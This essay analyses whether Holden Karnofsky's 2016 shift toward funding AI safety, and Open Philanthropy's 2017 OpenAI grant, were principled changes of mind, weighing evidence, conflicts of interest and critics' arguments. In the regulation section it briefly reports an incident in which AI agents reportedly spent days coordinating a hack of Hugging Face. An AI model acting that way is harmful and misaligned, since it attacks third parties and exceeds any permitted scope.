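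Money may no longer be the main constraint. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that it is limited by its own staff time. Karnofsky had the same difficulty in 2016, when the sums were far smaller. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The organisation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. In 2016 Karnofsky advised seeking a lot of input before making major grants, and the change makes sense mainly if time really is short.

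### The fear of premature regulation

In 2016 Karnofsky thought government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or even harmful. It might slow down beneficial systems that posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He worried that if Open Philanthropy paid people to study misuse, they would have an incentive to attract attention, which would make bad laws more likely. He was still interested in funding careful analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if the analysts argued against it for the foreseeable future.

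Governments moved more slowly than he feared. The European Union adopted its AI Act only in 2024, eight years after he called premature regulation "a live risk". His belief that existing systems posed few risks is also out of date. Coefficient Giving mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days coordinating a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Some funders now support restrictions openly. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws and off-switches among his priorities. MIRI wants to halt AI progress. Coefficient Giving has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

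Karnofsky was probably right that laws written in 2016 would have fitted the technology badly, since legislators would have been thinking of game-playing programs and image recognition rather than agents that write software. But he also argued that philanthropists should start early because fields and institutions take many years to grow. Government offices that understand AI well enough to regulate it also take many years to build.

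## Was the reversal principled?

Karnofsky had good reasons for most of what he changed, and he published more of them than funders usually do. He did less well at holding himself to the standards he had set for SI, and he fell furthest short in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI.

People can change their minds sincerely, and even correctly, for bad reasons. If Karnofsky had dropped an objection only because his friends had dropped it, he would have been right by luck at best. Four tests help to tell a principled change from a convenient one:

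1. Did he follow conditions he had stated in advance?
2. Did he respond to new evidence?
3. Did he apply the same standards before and after?
4. Does something else, such as friendship or money, explain the change better?

Someone could pass all four and still be wrong about AI.

Later retellings have also made the change look bigger than it was. When 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Open Philanthropy funds, interviewed Karnofsky for its podcast in 2023, it introduced him as someone who had once doubted that AI was important or risky. But he had already called the risks enormous in 2010. He changed his mind about what the experts' silence meant and whether anyone could do useful work yet, which takes less explaining than if he had once thought AI harmless.

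### What he said would change his mind

Karnofsky ended his 2012 essay with a list of things that might improve his opinion of SI. He also wrote that he was unlikely to think well of its work until it answered his three main objections clearly or changed its positions.

| What could change his view of SI | What had happened by August 2016 |
|---|---|
| Official replies of up to 50,000 words | SI sent about 13,940 words in 2012, which did not persuade him. |
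| More impressive achievements | Expert reviewers were mostly unimpressed by MIRI's recent results. |
| More impressive endorsements | Stuart Russell and others took the danger seriously, but few experts praised MIRI's research. |
| New positions | MIRI had added a machine-learning programme to its theoretical work. |

MIRI therefore received its first grant without having clearly met any of these conditions. Karnofsky did not quite break his word, because Open Philanthropy still had a low opinion of MIRI's research when it made the grant. But in 2012 he had advised donors not to give to such an organisation, and he no longer followed that advice.

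These conditions applied only to SI. His June 2014 note contains a more relevant condition, for AI risk as a cause. In a passage that Open Philanthropy reprinted in 2016, he hoped "to make this cause a priority" if experts were neglecting useful work, as he suspected. He wrote this a few weeks before *Superintelligence* came out and about two years before he acted on it, so he did not invent the condition to fit the decision.

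The rule was loose, though, because Karnofsky never said what evidence would convince him that the experts had good reasons after all, and he decided for himself when the condition was met. In his favour, he took his other criteria seriously when they counted against funding AI safety. In early 2015, for example, he worried that AI safety was no longer neglected. He would have been unlikely to raise that problem himself if he had been looking for an excuse to fund it.

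### Predictions that failed

Karnofsky fairly clearly based his reversal on new evidence. In 2012 he could not have known how researchers would receive Bostrom's book, what people would say at the Puerto Rico conference, or how far deep learning would advance by 2016.

Some of this evidence contradicted his expectations. He recalled that he would have strongly predicted AI researchers would ignore or pan the book. He had also tried to become more like people with conventional achievements. He supposed his opinions would move closer to theirs as he learned more about the subjects effective altruists cared about, but they moved further away.

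He cited no record of either prediction from before the event, so readers have to trust his memory. Hindsight bias usually makes people remember having expected whatever happened, so his recollection of being surprised is more believable. The second prediction was a weaker test than the first, because he was spending more time with effective altruists and people often drift towards the views of those they talk to. He did say that he had also spent more time with conventionally successful people, and had not come to find their ideas more relevant to his work.

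### An open letter that counted either way

The evidence was new, but Karnofsky's staff did not always reason well from it. For example, in its 2015 report, Open Philanthropy treated the Puerto Rico open letter as a reason for concern both if the signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI and if they had not engaged with the question.

Let D mean that AI is dangerous and S that the signatories meant to support such research. Before anyone knows what they meant, the probability of danger is

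P(D) = P(S) × P(D | S) + P(not S) × P(D | not S)

The starting probability is a weighted average of the two probabilities a person could end up with, so it can't be lower than both. Suppose it is 20%, and there is a 60% chance that the signatories meant what they signed. If learning that they did raises the probability to 24%, learning that they didn't must lower it to 14%, because 0.6 × 24% + 0.4 × 14% = 20%. A person who expects either answer to make them more worried should therefore be more worried already.

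Researchers could also have refused to sign, or signed and publicly rejected the idea of runaway AI. If either response would have made Open Philanthropy less worried, both kinds of signature could have made it more worried than it was before the letter existed. Its staff mentioned the lack of disclaimers, but they didn't say that disclaimers would have reassured them.

A better defence is that the two answers are evidence about different questions. Support from leading researchers is evidence that AI is dangerous, while if they haven't thought about it, the danger is more neglected and a funder has more left to do. Open Philanthropy's wording partly supports this reading, since it worried that people well placed to examine the issue weren't doing so.

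This defence supports each claim separately, but it doesn't support the idea that both answers strengthen the case for a grant. A grant's value is also a single quantity, so its starting value is again an average over the two answers. For simplicity, suppose the two answers are equally likely and a grant's value is the probability of danger multiplied by the share of useful work that nobody else is doing.

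| | The signatories meant it | They had not engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger | 24% | 16% |
| Share of useful work left undone | 50% | 80% |
| Value of a grant (the product) | 0.120 | 0.128 |

Before learning what the signatories meant, a funder should expect a value of 0.124. One answer raises it slightly and the other lowers it slightly. A funder who requires at least 0.1 will fund the work either way, and would have done so without asking. Open Philanthropy could fairly have said that neither answer was a reason to stop, but it went too far when it treated both as reasons for more concern.

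Its account of the researchers' silence is also open to question. A participant in the EA Forum discussion of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* doubted that most machine-learning researchers have a particular probability of an AI catastrophe in mind. Many probably filter the idea out because they see too little evidence for it. On that view, a signatory who ignored the question had applied a strict standard of evidence, similar to Karnofsky's in 2012, and wasn't necessarily careless.

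The mistake probably had little effect on the 2016 decision, as Karnofsky had better evidence by then. It is still awkward for him, since he had criticised SI for explaining away other people's disagreement. If agreement and indifference both count in favour of a view, critics will struggle to show that it is wrong.

### Did he hold himself to SI's standards?

In 2012 Karnofsky wanted the Singularity Institute to argue its case in public, win support from impressive outsiders and engage with its critics. Four years later he engaged well with critics himself. He looked for sceptical AI researchers and published a list of his own reservations.

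Karnofsky did worse at arguing his case in public. His forecast of transformative AI relied on private discussions with his friends Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt. He saw the risk of relying on them too heavily, but thought it would be a mistake to discard what he had learned just because they were his friends or weren't a representative group. That is reasonable, but SI's best arguments, according to Muehlhauser, had also existed mainly in conversation, and Karnofsky had still faulted SI for this.

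Karnofsky's reversal is easier to defend because SI was asking strangers for donations, while Open Philanthropy was mainly spending the money of two donors who could question him directly. In his 2016 account, he compared Open Philanthropy to a hedge fund, where a change in how the leaders see the world can change the whole strategy. A funder like that owes the public less proof than a charity that asks for its money. Still, this is an odd position for Karnofsky, who started GiveWell partly because foundations wouldn't share what they knew.

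Karnofsky also stopped insisting on feedback loops. He relaxed this requirement for other causes as well as AI risk, which suggests he didn't drop it just to favour one cause. He had become more willing in general to follow simple arguments to surprising conclusions, and his examples included immigration policy and land-use reform. He kept stricter standards where he thought they belonged, as in the 2016 review of MIRI.

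Karnofsky still held the old rule in 2023, when he told 80,000 Hours that he was very sympathetic to people who would rather adapt to problems as they arise, and that this was usually the right approach. He made an exception for AI because progress might become too fast for anyone to adapt. In 2016 he had mentioned speed mainly as something that could make the risks worse, but by 2023 much of his case for preparing early depended on it. Either he had found a better justification for the exception or he had needed a new one.

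### Friends who changed their minds together

The obvious alternative explanation is that Karnofsky started to worry about AI because he moved to San Francisco and spent his time with people who worried about it. He lived with Nick Beckstead, and he had himself raised the risk of an "echo chamber".

The timing counts against the simplest version of the argument that personal ties changed Karnofsky's mind. Beckstead and Amodei gave him feedback on the 2012 critique before he published it. Amodei also took his side against Tallinn in 2011 and against Yudkowsky in 2013. If knowing Beckstead and Amodei had been enough to change Karnofsky's mind, he should have changed it sooner.

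A subtler objection, that Karnofsky and his friends influenced one another, is harder to dismiss. In 2011 Amodei doubted that anyone could usefully prepare for an AI so unlike anything that existed. By 2016 he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so he and Karnofsky had moved in the same direction. They were probably both responding to the same evidence, such as the success of deep learning, and persuading each other.

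People who talk to each other constantly also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. If n estimates are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging them is only as good as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With three advisers and a correlation of 0.7, that is 1.25 independent estimates. Adding the three other young researchers he consulted would raise it only to about 1.33. The correlation is an assumption, so the exact figures matter less than how little the extra people add.

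Before he changed his mind, his contacts in what became the effective altruism community also had a psychological explanation for his view. They thought he was rejecting their ideas because of an "absurdity heuristic", a gut resistance to anything that sounds weird. He admitted that this might have been a major factor, though he had thought hard about the possibility at the time. So some people could say he resisted the ideas because they sounded strange, and others could say he gave in because his friends no longer found them strange. These explanations could both be partly right, but neither settles whether the arguments were good.

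### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

The social explanation fits the OpenAI grant better than it fits the May 2016 decision. In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit less than two years old that aimed to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. It had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in reply. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) records a grant of $10 million a year for three years, for which Open Philanthropy received no shares. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, oversee its safety and governance work with one other director, and visit about once a week.

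Open Philanthropy said that the case for the grant depended more on its partnership with OpenAI than on anything the money would buy. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on risk. It also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred being well placed to react to events over committing to one line of research. It said that explaining its full thinking about the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult".

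The same document disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers discount a judgment, but it doesn't make the judgment independent. Open Philanthropy had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the two best organisations for its purpose, largely on the advice of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. It consulted other AI labs and safety organisations, but it published nothing comparable to the outside reviews of MIRI's research, although the OpenAI grant was 60 times as large as MIRI's first. The comparison is a little unfair, since Open Philanthropy was judging MIRI on research and OpenAI mainly on influence. Even so, OpenAI had closer ties to Karnofsky and appears to have faced less public scrutiny.

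Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, made a different criticism, arguing that if OpenAI hardly needed the $30 million, it must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He was replying to people who had called the seat cheap because the grant was only 3% of the money OpenAI eventually expected to have. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so later donors would take it as a strong sign of approval.

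In the comments he turned this into a dilemma. If the money made a difference to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation that he thought increased the danger. If it made no difference, Open Philanthropy was contributing its reputation instead. One commenter answered that OpenAI already had money, famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it didn't need anyone's approval. Another pointed out that donors had only pledged the billion dollars, so $30 million might be a large share of what OpenAI could spend, in which case the first objection would apply.

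Open Philanthropy's best answer is that a director might steer OpenAI well enough to outweigh either drawback. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happened. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an EA Forum discussion, one participant described OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation to join in, with no hard feelings if Open Philanthropy declined. This is a good reply to people who think the grant created OpenAI, but it also suggests that the money bought little leverage. Another comment noted that it is hard to establish what any one board member changed.

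A commenter under Hoffman's post explained why the grant hurt some of MIRI's supporters. They had suffered socially for worrying about AI before it was fashionable, and now the money was going to more respectable people who had dismissed the problem three years earlier. The commenter admitted that these latecomers might do better work. The complaint is understandable, but a funder has to judge who can reduce the danger now, and having noticed it first is limited evidence of that ability.

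Karnofsky's ties to the industry later became much closer. Daniela Amodei, now his wife, co-founded Anthropic and became its president, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board because of the conflict of interest. He joined Anthropic in 2025. According to Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him, he works there on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. "I'm not exactly a neutral party here," he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025. He added that one reason he worked at the company was that he had no neutrality to offer a non-profit.

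None of this can explain a decision Karnofsky made in May 2016, before Anthropic existed. His relationships at the time are less clear. In September 2016 he named only Beckstead among his housemates, and described the others as sympathetic to effective altruism but not closely involved in it. Neither that account nor the disclosure six months later gives the date when Dario Amodei and Christiano moved in or when Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei became a couple.

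His present position does matter for what he argues now. He told Wiblin that if everyone who shared his fears left the AI companies, progress would slow only a little and the world would on balance be worse off. He may be right, but his household would lose a lot of money if Anthropic's staff came to believe the opposite.

### Too late, a mistake, or about right?

Yudkowsky thinks Open Philanthropy got AI badly wrong. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he invited readers to correct his facts before he published a fuller critique of effective altruism. Someone on his side can argue that Karnofsky spent years deferring to experts who didn't exist. He assumed there were good counterarguments he hadn't heard, and he took a long time to check. GiveWell Labs could consider any cause from September 2011, but it didn't start investigating AI risk until 28 months later. It then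 learned a lot from conversations with three professors, which it could have arranged in 2012. MIRI and Bostrom's institute were so small that even a modest grant would have helped them a lot.

This is a strong case for investigating earlier, and Karnofsky largely accepted it in his 2016 account, where he resolved to spend more time on strange-sounding ideas and to demand less proof that experts had simply ignored them. It is a weaker case for agreeing with Yudkowsky earlier, because two of the three professors still had doubts in 2014 and deep learning gave less reason for concern in 2012. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, an EA Forum post, calls Yudkowsky's record of predictions fairly mixed at best and says he is prone to dramatic, overconfident views, though it also treats misaligned AI as an extremely serious risk. Yudkowsky's 2013 remark that neural networks had "lost"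 would be a fair example of that overconfidence. Karnofsky was wrong to rely so much on experts' silence, but he didn't have to rely on Yudkowsky instead.

Other critics think he should have kept his original view. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, says in Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* that he wants people to spend more time and money on today's most pressing problems. Another podcast episode, *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, covers his main complaints, which are that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence and that people who warn of extinction tend to move towards risks that nobody can properly examine. Both complaints are easy to make against an estimate based on unpublished conversations among friends.

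Thorstad has also challenged the arithmetic behind large estimates of the value of preventing extinction. In a simple model from his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, each century that humanity survives is worth 1, and the chance of extinction in each century is r. The expected value of the future is then (1 − r)/r. If people remove all the risk from this century but none from later ones, the value rises to 1/r. The gain is always 1, or one century's worth of value, so removing this century's risk is worth no more when the risk is higher. With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4 before and 5 after, and with a risk of 1%, it is worth 99 before and 100 after.

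The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Removing this century's risk then raises the value of the future from 800 to 1,000. People who worry about AI often believe something like this, because they expect the danger to come with the arrival of superintelligence and to fall if humanity survives it. But they have to argue for this, and Thorstad doubts that they have.

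Karnofsky's 2016 case depended less on the distant future. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone then alive would have meant about 74 million expected deaths. The EA Forum post *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, which complains that effective altruists mostly ignore Thorstad's criticism, concedes that AI safety might be worth its cost for present lives alone.

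The sceptics have a stronger case when they question whether the money would help. Assuming $5,000 per life saved, spending $30 million on malaria prevention would save 6,000 people, and evaluators could check much of the result, but nobody could promise that a seat on OpenAI's board would save anyone. Karnofsky had looked for critics mainly among AI researchers, who could judge whether the technology was plausible but had no special knowledge of whether a donor should fund work on AI risk instead of malaria nets.

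One can also argue that he changed his view by about the right amount. He gave AI a high priority without claiming that disaster was likely, and he kept his doubts about MIRI. Muehlhauser, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, defends similar caution in *lukeprog's quick takes*, his short posts on the EA Forum. He says he disagrees with more pessimistic people partly over how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology in poorly understood circumstances. He gives some weight to what many others think, which makes him more agnostic. He still wants people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to say so loudly.

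A moderate view isn't right just because it is moderate, and Muehlhauser isn't a neutral judge of his own employer. But a funder in 2016 didn't have to know whether the chance of catastrophe was 2% or 50%. Either figure would have justified serious work on a problem that so few people were studying, provided that some of the work had a reasonable chance of helping, which was the main thing the funder was betting on.

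### "To what extent was I mistaken?"

Near the end of his 2016 account, Karnofsky asked whether he had been "mistaken" in his old views, several of which he already accepted were wrong. He used "mistaken" to mean that he should have changed them sooner and easily could have, or that he had held them for bad reasons, such as stubbornness or a wish to avoid associating with low-status people. The term also covered misunderstanding the arguments or contradicting himself.

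He knew of no good way to find out whether he had been mistaken in this sense, but he didn't feel that he had. He had talked at length with people who held the opposing views, understood their basic reasoning and considered whether his own motives were distorting his judgment. He had changed his mind gradually, mostly because of new observations, rather than by suddenly discovering a fallacy. He accepted that some people had educated themselves better in the same time and had rationally disagreed with him. He also wouldn't call readers unreasonable for keeping his old views, since his new ones might be just as flawed or worse.

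This is unusually candid for the head of a large funder, but it leaves out the best argument against him. Karnofsky defended his motives and logic fairly convincingly, but he said much less about whether he could easily have changed his mind sooner, which was the first part of his own definition. A person can follow every argument he hears and still be at fault for not asking the people whose opinion he relies on. Karnofsky gave the experts' silence more weight than anything else he knew about SI, and GiveWell did not start asking them systematically until 2014.
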